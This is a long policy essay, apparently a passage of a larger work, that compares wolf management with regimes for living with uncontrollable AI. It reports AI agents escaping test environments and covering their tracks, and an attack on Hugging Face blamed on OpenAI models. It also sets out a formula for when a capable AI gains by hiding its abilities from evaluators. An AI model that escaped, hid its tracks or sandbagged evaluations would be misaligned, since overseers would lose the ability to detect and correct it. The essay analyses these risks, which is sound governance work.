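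Stien (2017), in *Blood may buy goodwill*, found another possible cause. Wisconsin's packs were less likely to breed in years when culling was legal for longer. When Stien included breeding in the model, the estimated effect in Wisconsin changed sign, and legal culling appeared, if anything, to reduce poaching. Culling may itself have reduced breeding by killing parents, so the policy could have slowed population growth without increasing poaching.

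Swedish researchers had better data. Since 2001, they and their Norwegian colleagues have analysed about 12,500 samples of wolf droppings and urine and identified 1,929 wolves, all but six of which they could trace to known parents. In *Poaching-related disappearance rate of wolves in Sweden* (2020), Liberg, Suutarinen and colleagues used such records to follow 444 wolves that lived in territorial pairs between 2000 and 2017. Hunters and officials legally killed 103, and 31 died in traffic or of natural causes. The authorities confirmed that poachers had killed 20, and another 189 disappeared without a known cause.

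Most of the missing wolves were probably poached. *Ökande illegal jakt* (Sand, Liberg and colleagues, 2020), a Swedish summary of the study, reports that the yearly survey had only a 2 percent chance of missing a given wolf. Among wolves with radio collars, whose causes of death are easier to establish, illegal killing accounted for 64 percent of deaths. The share of wolves that disappeared each year rose from 9 percent in the first decade to 21 percent in 2011–2017.

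Liberg and colleagues found that disappearances increased with the size of the wolf population and decreased with legal culling, the opposite of the American result. But the effect of culling was statistically significant in only one of their two models, and population size had an effect 2.5 to 4.5 times as strong.

*Modelling concerns confound evaluations of legal wolf-killing*, a 2020 letter by Treves and two co-authors, points out that in the raw yearly figures, more wolves disappeared in years when hunters legally killed more (a correlation of 0.69). The relationship became negative only after Liberg and colleagues adjusted for population size, which was closely correlated with the culling rate (0.86). When two causes rise together so closely over only 17 years, small changes in the model can reverse the result. The American data have the same weakness.

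Nobody has shown that legal culling makes people more tolerant of wolves, and the evidence that it encourages poaching is also weak. Legal culling clearly does not end poaching. *Poaching regulates the legally hunted wolf population in Finland* found that poachers killed more wolves there than legal hunters did.

A government might try something similar with AI by licensing a few companies to run a restricted model, in the hope that fewer people would run it secretly. To know whether this worked, it would have to count the secret copies. Sweden could detect hidden killing because its survey identifies individual wolves by the DNA they leave in the snow, so it does not depend on poachers reporting themselves. Copies of a model can be identical, and there is no comparable survey of them.

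### How Europe lowered the wolf's protection

Europe had at least 21,500 wolves by 2022, about 19,000 of them in the EU. Di Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a 58 percent increase from 12,000 a decade earlier, but that percentage matches an increase from 12,000 to the EU's 19,000. An increase to 21,500 would be 79 percent. Either way, wolves have clearly recovered, with numbers up in 19 of the 34 countries surveyed and down in only three.

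Until 2025, EU law strictly protected wolves in most member states, whose governments could permit killing them only under narrow exceptions. In September 2023 the European Commission announced that it would reconsider this protection and asked for data on wolves and the damage they do. The Brussels Times' *How the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry on the protection of wolves* reports that the request was open for 18 days, compared with 12 weeks for a standard public consultation. The Commission received more than 19,000 replies, but under 2 percent contained the requested data. It also published a 109-page analysis and maintained that attacks on livestock had increased and were affecting more regions.

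On 6 December 2024 the committee of the Bern Convention, a treaty on European wildlife, approved the EU's proposal to move the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected". In May 2025 the European Parliament used an urgent procedure to approve the matching change in EU law by 371 votes to 162, with 37 abstentions, according to its *Habitats Directive*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/1237* (2025), member states have until 15 January 2027 to adapt their laws. They may now allow regular hunting if they keep the wolf population in good condition, or they may keep strict protection.

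The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened an inquiry into the evidence and the consultation behind the change. The Commission missed three deadlines for its reply. In September 2025, after the change had become law, the Ombudsman closed the case without a finding because five other organisations had already gone to court over it.

Saz-Carranza and Serrano i Sorroca, in *The downgrading of wolf protection in the European Union*, criticise the consultation as rushed and argue that the evidence favoured a different decision. Still, a rule made for a rare animal should be open to revision once the animal is common, and rural people had been asking for years for this one to be revised. The procedure was the weak point because no one had said in advance what number of wolves or dead sheep would justify a change, so both sides could claim that the figures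 supported them.

Monitoring may also weaken as it becomes more important. Countries tend to watch small, newly returned wolf populations closely and larger ones less so. Di Bernardi and colleagues warn that where people hunt wolves, local declines will be hard to detect without thorough yearly surveys. The same could happen with AI agents, because a regulator with a fixed budget will find it hard to give ten million agents the close attention that ten get in a laboratory.

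### Detecting and attributing AI incidents

The company whose system caused an incident is often the first to have evidence of it, and sometimes the only one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some agents had broken out of test environments or covered their tracks. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for the report. The count is a minimum because it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. It also does not show how often such incidents occur, because it does not include the tasks that agents performed without trouble.

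In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Attribution was slow even though OpenAI had run the test itself and had records of it. Investigators of an escaped system may not have these advantages. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

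A regulator can also make detection harder by choosing the wrong trigger. Suppose that people will halt any AI they find to be highly capable. Mohseni shows that, if such systems are not too common, a capable AI gains by hiding its ability whenever

cost of hiding < (1 − chance of detection) × value of continuing.

If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators detect 80 percent of attempts to hide capability, hiding is worthwhile for the AI as long as it sacrifices less than 20 by doing so. All capable systems then appear weak, and evaluators learn nothing about capability from the evaluations. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

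### Reporting duties and outside investigations

Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above that threshold.

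A developer can't report an incident before it knows of one. Suppose that an escaped system doubles its number of copies every day and that its developer takes a week to notice. If the developer then uses all the time the law allows, the authorities hear of the escape after 10 days under a 72-hour rule and after 22 days under a 15-day rule. Starting from one copy, there would be

2^10 = 1,024 copies or 2^22 ≈ 4.2 million copies.

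The shorter deadline makes a large difference in this invented case, but even 1,024 copies might be too many to find. If the developer noticed the escape after one day instead of seven, the copies would have doubled six fewer times, and either number would be 64 times smaller.

These duties also fall on developers, who may know little about a system after it has escaped. Hospitals, banks and data-centre operators would be the first to see the damage it did later. A coexistence regime would also need reports from them, including reports of attacks they could not trace. Otherwise, official records would list fewer incidents as developers lost track of their systems, even if the damage continued.

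Someone also has to check what the developers report. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

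OpenAI agreed to work with METR after the Hugging Face attack. But METR is a nonprofit and depends on companies for access. A company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse, or grant access too brief or narrow to reveal much. Companies that cooperate could then end up with a worse public record than those that don't.

The European Union has powers that do not depend on a company's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers are a substantial threat to a company that sells AI in Europe, but they would have little effect on a copy of a model with no provider or on a bankrupt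 developer.

### Who may order a response and change the limits

In November 2026 a court in Schwerin, in north-eastern Germany, stopped a statewide order to shoot wolves. The court found that the ministry lacked the legal authority to issue it, according to Wolfsschutz Deutschland's *Von wegen Klageerfolg* (2026). Within two weeks, the minister was moving the decision to the districts. People had not agreed on the policy or on who was entitled to carry it out. Wolfsschutz Deutschland is not a neutral source, because it campaigns against wolf hunting, but the legal problem it describes is common.

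A two-week delay matters little with wolves but could decide the outcome of an AI emergency. Officials would need to know beforehand who may order a data centre to disconnect a customer or shut down, how long the order lasts, and who compensates the other customers for their losses. They would also need agreements with other countries, because copies of the system may be running abroad, where a national order does not apply.

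The power to change the limits on harm is a separate matter. Sweden sets a reference level for wolves, the population it considers sufficient. In November 2026 the European Commission again criticised Sweden for setting it too low and questioned even the new level of 220 (Johansson 2026, *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik*). Although the Commission had itself proposed weaker protection for wolves, it still holds governments to a minimum they did not choose.

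An AI regime would need an outside check of this kind, because the government that sets the limits may also want the tax revenue or military advantage of looser limits. EU wolf law sets a minimum level of protection and lets each country be stricter. The same structure would suit AI, since one country hosting dangerous systems could put all the others at risk.

Loosening a limit on an AI system is also harder to undo than loosening a limit on hunting. Wolves have returned to areas where people once wiped them out, so a government that allows too much hunting can often correct its mistake. If a government let an AI system into its power grid and the system copied itself elsewhere, a new law could not recall the copies. Officials should therefore be able to tighten a limit quickly on early evidence, but should have to meet a much higher standard to loosen one.

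### When only AI can police AI

Human inspectors may be too slow to stop an AI attack, so they will probably use other AI systems to detect and respond to one. Monitors of the same kind as the systems they watch can fail along with them, but an AI enforcer raises a problem even if it comes from a different source.

Mohseni asks what would happen if laws still protected people who had lost all leverage because AI systems no longer needed them or had anything to fear from them. Something would have to enforce those laws. If another AI enforced them, people's safety would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If a constraint inside the AI systems enforced them, that constraint would be a form of alignment. Mohseni concludes that in both cases binding institutions only "move the alignment question to the enforcer". Adding a second AI to watch the first enforcer would raise the same question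 again.

Shifting the safety question to an enforcer could still help, because the enforcer has a narrower job and may be easier to make safe than the systems it polices. People could run it on machines they own, limit it to cutting connections or power, and test it regularly with staged violations. But these restrictions could make it lose to an opponent that has none, as Vermeer feared for programs that hunt a rogue AI.

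Mohseni's argument applies fully only once people have lost all their leverage. Until then, people can do part of the enforcing. A guard who can unplug a cable need not be as clever as the system on the other end, provided that the guard knows when to do it and the system cannot talk them out of it. A regime in which people do some of the enforcing is slower and more expensive, but it depends less on an AI enforcer's alignment.

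### Who controls what the AI needs

Even while AI systems depend on people, they may depend on only a few. Mohseni shows that people gain from an AI's dependence only if they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere.

Suppose electricity is worth 100 to an AI system and ten identical countries could each supply all of it. Without a deal, each country gets 5. If one country demands 50, another will accept 49, and they will keep undercutting each other until the supplier gets about 5, the same as with no deal. This happens however badly the AI needs electricity. A country that controls the whole supply can demand much more, and so can all ten if they bargain together and none makes a separate deal.

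Control over advanced chips and data centres could provide this kind of leverage, and several proposals for governing AI rely on it. But the leverage would belong to whoever held the chips. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI cares nothing for them, the group's members stay better off than they were before AI until it is nearly independent. Everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much earlier. Whether they do well then depends on how the small group treats them, a problem Mohseni likens to AI alignment.

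If many countries and companies can supply chips and power, competition among them removes their leverage over AI. If only a few can, they may use their leverage for themselves, for example by trading access to chips for protection of their own networks while attacks continue elsewhere. A coalition with a binding agreement to share the benefits would be better than either arrangement, but it would be fragile because an AI system could offer any one member slightly more to leave.

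A rogue AI that runs on hijacked machines doesn't have to buy its computing power from anyone. The countries and companies that make chips could still deny it new ones, but owners all over the world would have to cooperate to find the machines it already uses. Those who had gained nothing from the chip makers' leverage would have little reason to help.

### Who could consent to the remaining risk

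A herder who finds wolves intolerable can take a heavy loss and sell the flock or move, but nobody could move away from an AI system that threatened power, money and communications everywhere.

A national parliament can accept risks on behalf of its own citizens, but most of the people at risk might live elsewhere. Suppose that a country with 4 percent of the world's population approves a regime that leaves one chance in 500 each year of a disaster killing a million people, spread evenly around the world. The expected toll is

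1,000,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000 deaths a year,

of which 1,920 would be abroad. The country's voters could reasonably be said to have accepted the other 80. A company's customers can consent to even less, since they can accept only the risk to themselves.

Unanimous consent is impossible in practice, and requiring it would let any single government block a regime that protected everyone else. An international vote would be more realistic, though a majority could leave a minority with most of the losses, as has happened with wolves. Krauss and colleagues argue that conflicts over wildlife arise partly because governments exclude local communities from conservation decisions, and that fences and payments alone do not resolve these conflicts.

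Consent also requires a real option to refuse. People can refuse the whole risk only before a dangerous system is built or released. Once it has escaped and cannot be recalled, they can refuse only particular terms, such as which networks get protection first or how large a yearly loss the authorities will tolerate. Accepting those terms does not mean forgiving whoever created the danger, and it should not count as approval for releasing the next system.

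The people most exposed to the losses could still have a say in the terms. They could hold seats on the body that sets the limits, see the figures it relies on, and force a review when losses exceed a number agreed in advance. Limits could also expire after a few years unless that body renewed them, so that a temporary arrangement did not become permanent by default. People not yet born cannot take part in any of this, which is a strong reason to keep looking for a way to remove the system even if everyone alive has learned to live with it.

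## The case against accepting uncontrollable systems

Many researchers think people should avoid ever needing a coexistence regime. The best-known statement of this view is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to have goals that nobody chose, and to kill everyone by using up the Earth's resources in pursuit of those goals.

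Other critics give different reasons. Most of them object to building such systems, and a few also object to planning for life with them.

### People as the weaker party

People have more power than the wolves and lions they live alongside. They wiped out wolves in Britain and in nearly all of the contiguous United States, and today's packs survive because laws restrain people who could easily kill them. If tolerance fails, a government can resume shooting the animals.

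If an AI system were more capable than people, people would be in the wolves' place, and their survival would depend on what the AI wanted and how much they got in its way. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that an AI with great autonomy, broad abilities and superhuman intelligence would be a second intelligent species on Earth and, if development continued, would replace ours. Such an AI might treat people well, but they would no longer decide their own future.

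Other differences make carnivores easier to live with than AI systems. Europe's recovering wolves took 12 to 15 years to double in number, depending on the published total used, whereas a program can double as fast as machines become available to run it. Aguirre thinks superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people. At 300 times human speed, an AI would have the equivalent of 25 days to think during officials' two-hour emergency meeting. Unlike wolves, AI systems could also share what they learn with every copy and behave well just to pass an inspection.

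*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage, written long before the book, in which Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to improve itself could become more capable very quickly by human standards. He concludes that strategies that rely on people reacting to an AI, restraining it or punishing it would then be unlikely to work in the long run. If he is right, sanctions and any monitoring that needs a human response would fail first.

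*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps. In one chain, AI surpasses people, a far more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and people therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest its decisions. The last step is the weakest, because an AI that can predict what people will do may still be unable to stop them.

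*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to offer a more hopeful view. It argues that agents powerful enough to hurt each other have alternatives to conquest, and that a misaligned AI would very probably cooperate with people or avoid them. This argument applies to moderately capable systems but not to a superintelligence, because it requires both sides to be powerful. When only one side is, it can wipe out the other, as people did to wolves in Britain.

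Yudkowsky also doubts that a superintelligence would leave people alone, even if sparing them cost it almost nothing. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. In 2024 he compared this with asking a man who owns $170 billion for the same share of his fortune:

$170 billion × 0.00000000045 ≈ $77.

A rich man could easily afford to give a stranger a small sum, but he would not give it to every stranger who asked. One reply is that many rich people give away far more than that, and an AI may need very little concern for people to make such a small sacrifice. If people need only the Earth's share of sunlight, Mohseni's formula for a fully independent AI gives a minimum alignment of less than one millionth, even at a capability of 1,000. But this argument holds only if the AI can reach the rest of the Sun's energy without first using up the Earth, and Yudkowsky and Soares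 expect it to start with the Earth.

"Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a critique of the book by Matthew Barnett and two co-authors, is among the main responses listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* No one can test a prediction about a superintelligence before one exists, but researchers can test part of the argument by staging contests in which AI attackers become steadily more capable than the people and simpler programs defending a network. Coexistence with somewhat superior systems looks possible if the defenders' results decline slowly as the gap widens, while a sudden collapse at a small gap would support the case against it.

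### Whether control is possible at all

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that full control of a superintelligence is impossible. He distinguishes four types of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good.

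The car's decisions may improve at each stage, but the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control. He also describes a paradox of explicit control. No machine can follow the order "Disobey!" because obeying it would mean disobeying, and disobeying it would also violate the order.

The paradox does not rule out every form of control. A lamp cannot obey the order in the paradox either, but people can still switch it off. A coexistence regime needs a few specific powers, such as cutting the electricity to a building, and these may be possible even if complete control is not.

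Aguirre suggests what adequate control would look like in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. Developers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes they will be able to prove mathematically that a person can shut a program down.

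Such a proof would settle the disagreement with Yampolskiy for a particular program, as far as its assumptions held. But a proof that a system stops when it receives a signal would not rule out the system persuading an operator not to send one. Nor would it help with a system that had already escaped and lacked that property.

### A worst case without a ceiling

Large carnivores do kill people. Giulia Bombieri and co-authors, writing in *PLOS Biology* in 2023, collected 5,440 reported attacks by 12 species of large cats, wild dogs and bears between 1950 and 2019. About 32 percent were fatal, or roughly 1,740 deaths in 70 years, which is about 25 a year worldwide. The real toll is certainly higher, since many attacks go unreported. Wolves also kill about 56,000 domestic animals a year in the European Union. These losses are painful for the families and farmers, but they are limited because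 a predator has to attack its victims one by one.

An AI system has no such ceiling. Suppose that a coexistence regime leaves a 0.1 percent chance each year of an irreversible catastrophe. Over a century, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5 percent.

If an uncontrollable AI system had a constant 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the cumulative risk would reach one half after 693 years. A government that considered only its own four-year term would see a risk of 0.4 percent and might well accept it, as might each of its successors. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, even one year's risk would amount to 8 million expected deaths.

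The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and a real risk would not stay constant. If the risk started there and halved every ten years, the total would never exceed about 2 percent. If it doubled every ten years, catastrophe would be almost certain within a century. The trend matters more than the starting figure, so a regime should be judged partly by whether it lowers the risk from one decade to the next.

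Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating severe harm as already irreversible. They distinguish human extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence. A disaster leads to one of these outcomes only if a failure spreads and people fail both to stop it and to recover from it. Each step needs its own evidence. People live in scattered places and different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Their analysis also supports investing in recovery, because halving the chance of any one necessary step halves the chance of the whole sequence.

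Once a dangerous system exists, people also have to compare the risk of living with it to the risk of trying to remove it. An attempt that was certain to remove the system but had a 5 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe would be as dangerous as about 51 years of coexistence at a risk of 0.1 percent a year. People should therefore wait if they expect to find a safer method within 20 years, but try now if they expect to find none for a century.

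People cannot tell from experience alone which risk is larger. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were constant, they would need about 3,000 years without one to be 95 percent confident that the chance was below 0.1 percent. They would have to estimate it from near misses, tests of each barrier and the ways the system could cause harm, and critics and supporters of coexistence could easily interpret that evidence differently.

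### Whether planning weakens prevention

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares building superintelligence to drinking poison. The chance that a brilliant doctor might save the drinker's life is no reason to drink it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss unlikely ways people might survive mainly to explain why they would still turn out badly, and they do not want such scenarios to distract anyone from stopping the AI industry.

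A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) raises a similar objection. When the study asked experts how to make people and systems more resilient to AI, the contributor replied that the questions seemed to assume people would still exist.

Planning for coexistence could weaken prevention. A developer might tell regulators that society could cope with an escape. A government might pay for backup systems with money it would otherwise have spent on inspecting laboratories. And companies that sold protection against rogue AI would lose business if the danger went away.

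Whether planning does more harm than good depends on two effects. Suppose that the chance of an escape is 1 percent a year, and that half of all escapes end in catastrophe. If a plan lowers that half to 30 percent, the yearly risk falls from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. The plan would do harm overall only if it made developers so careless that the chance of an escape rose above

0.5 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.67 percent.

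A plan that lowered the figure from 50 percent to only 45 percent would have a much smaller margin, because an increase in escapes from 1 to 1.11 percent would cancel its benefit. The most dangerous plans are therefore those that sound reassuring but lower the figure only slightly.

No one has measured this effect for AI. Climate researchers similarly worry that people who hear about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere will do less to cut emissions. In a study published in 2016, Christine Merk and two co-authors tested this in Germany by giving people the chance to pay for emission cuts. Those who had learned about the particles paid for more cuts, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. But the participants had nothing to gain from emissions, whereas an AI company earns money by releasing models, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

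Governments could reduce the moral hazard by barring developers from counting a coexistence regime as a safeguard when they argue that a model is safe to release. If some countries adopted emergency plans earlier than others, researchers could test whether the hazard is real by comparing developers' security spending in each country before and after adoption.

### Refusing to build and refusing to plan

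At least for systems short of superintelligence, most of the critics oppose building uncontrollable AI but still want a plan in case someone builds it.

Aguirre wants governments to block AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these or has them only to a limited degree. He thinks such tools are probably manageable if they stay roughly as capable as the best systems of early 2025, though people could still fail to manage them. He also writes that society is vulnerable to AI and its misuse in a great many places, some of which will take government-scale investment to protect.

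Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants no one to move towards superintelligence until scientists have found out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people. He has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition discusses how society could become more resilient.

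Yampolskiy's argument rules out any promise that coexistence with a superintelligence would be safe. Preparing for weaker systems could still be useful, because people might be able to control them well enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to rejecting plans for coexistence, since they expect a superintelligence to leave no one alive to carry them out. But even at MIRI, the technical governance team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), favours halting frontier AI and also covers how companies and governments should respond to an AI emergency. The contributor to the resilience study comes closest to refusing to plan, and holds that other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

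That is true of extinction, but prevention can also fail in less final ways. Thieves could steal a model before a ban took effect, or a country could ignore the ban. A halt on new models would not recall weights people had already downloaded, and RAND's analysis suggests that drastic tools for removing a widespread system are unreliable. Planning for such failures does not mean approving of them. A temporary regime could also give people time to find a better way to remove the system, as long as the risk of each extra year stayed low.

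The remaining disagreement is about how many dangerous systems would be only moderately capable. Plans for coexistence would often be useful if AI systems usually escaped or spread beyond human control well before they could defeat people, but hardly ever if the first system to escape for good were already a superintelligence.

### Risk that nobody agreed to

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Even a company that estimated the risk correctly would have no authority to take it on everyone else's behalf.

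The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the first to sign, and by 22 October the institute had counted more than 15,000 signatures. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, because it simply asked for adequate safety measures.

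*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a poll that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because the 95 percent who didn't support the current lack of regulation could include people who were undecided. The 64 percent is still a majority, though the poll covers only one country and comes from an organisation that campaigns for the prohibition.

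The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Its prohibition would not cover a less capable system that had spread too far to be recalled, although the people harmed by that system would not have consented to it either.

Opponents of a prohibition reply that waiting also imposes a loss on others without their consent. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre accepts that slower progress on cures without superintelligence would be a real loss. But he thinks waiting has a great advantage, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, while a catastrophe could not be undone.

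How long people should wait depends on how much safer the delay makes the result. Suppose that superintelligence would save 30 million lives a year, about half of all deaths, and that building it now has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. Building it now therefore costs 800 million lives on average. A ten-year delay costs 300 million lives, plus whatever risk remains:

- If research lowers the risk to 1 percent, the total is 300 + 80 = 380 million, and waiting is much better.
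- If research lowers it only to 8 percent, the total is 300 + 640 = 940 million, and waiting is worse.

With these figures, ten years of research would have to lower the risk by at least 3.75 percentage points. The calculation leaves out everyone born later, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also leaves out consent. Someone who believes that no company may gamble with other people's lives would reject the gamble even if the expected outcome were better, and no measurement could settle that part of the disagreement.

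### How the critics would prevent it

Most proposals for prevention rely on controlling computing power, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies make. Aguirre would first require companies to measure and report the computation they use. Governments would then cap the computation used to train a model, which limits how powerful it can become, and to run it, which limits how fast it can work. He would enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips. He also proposes strict liability for the most dangerous kinds of AI and tougher rules for riskier systems.

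A fixed cap on computation could become less effective as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a cap set 100 times below the dangerous level would lose its whole margin in less than seven years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would apply to more and more ordinary computers.

MIRI's governance team wants countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development everywhere on demand. A halt would last until researchers had good reason to think work could safely resume, which might take decades. The team compared this with three alternatives and judged the risks of each as follows.

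| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to develop AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in here means that harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. The ratings are the team's own judgements and assume countries manage to carry out the halt. The team admits that carrying it out would be difficult and that a halt is not a complete strategy. But countries that doubt they will ever need a halt could still build the switch, just as they could build a coexistence regime they hoped never to use.

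Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow AI down without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

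The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and during the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is evidence that delays can be useful, though the number does not show how many of the problems were serious.

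The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. The waiting periods would then delay that point by

6 × 14 = 84 days.

Amodei's longer periods would give 360 to 540 days on the same assumption. Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop, not just slow down. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals do not.

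The two men disagree about whether the extra time can make AI safe and about what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic could make the first disagreement easier to judge by publishing in advance which test results would lead it to stop. The second is harder to resolve unless Anthropic actually stops. The world would gain little time if one leading company stopped and the others carried on at the same speed, but it could gain a lot if that company's example or warning persuaded governments to act.

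### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up control voluntarily. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show a machine is safer, insisting on a human driver becomes irrational.

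Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Other AI leaders publicly took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. A month earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

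Amodei denied the same day that people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called it absurd to suggest he thought so. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its original report.

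The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks. Castro writes that Amodei did cite earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. His distinction could reconcile the two sets of remarks, but the boundary is unclear in practice. An AI that chooses one patient's treatment is completing a task, but if every hospital uses it, it in effect decides how a country rations medicine.

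*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how many such decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human influence without any AI seeking power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens, and organisations that keep people involved lose out to those that don't. Companies that profit from the change can also use their money to influence laws that might otherwise slow it.

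The result would be an AI system that people could neither direct nor remove, even though it had never escaped. Barriers against intruders would be useless because people would have let the system in themselves.

Checking whether people can still take back the decisions they have delegated would be a better guide to how close this is than assurances from Amodei or his rivals, which cannot show it. A hospital that lets an AI choose treatments can take that job back only while it employs doctors who can do it. It could test this by running one ward without the AI for a week each year.
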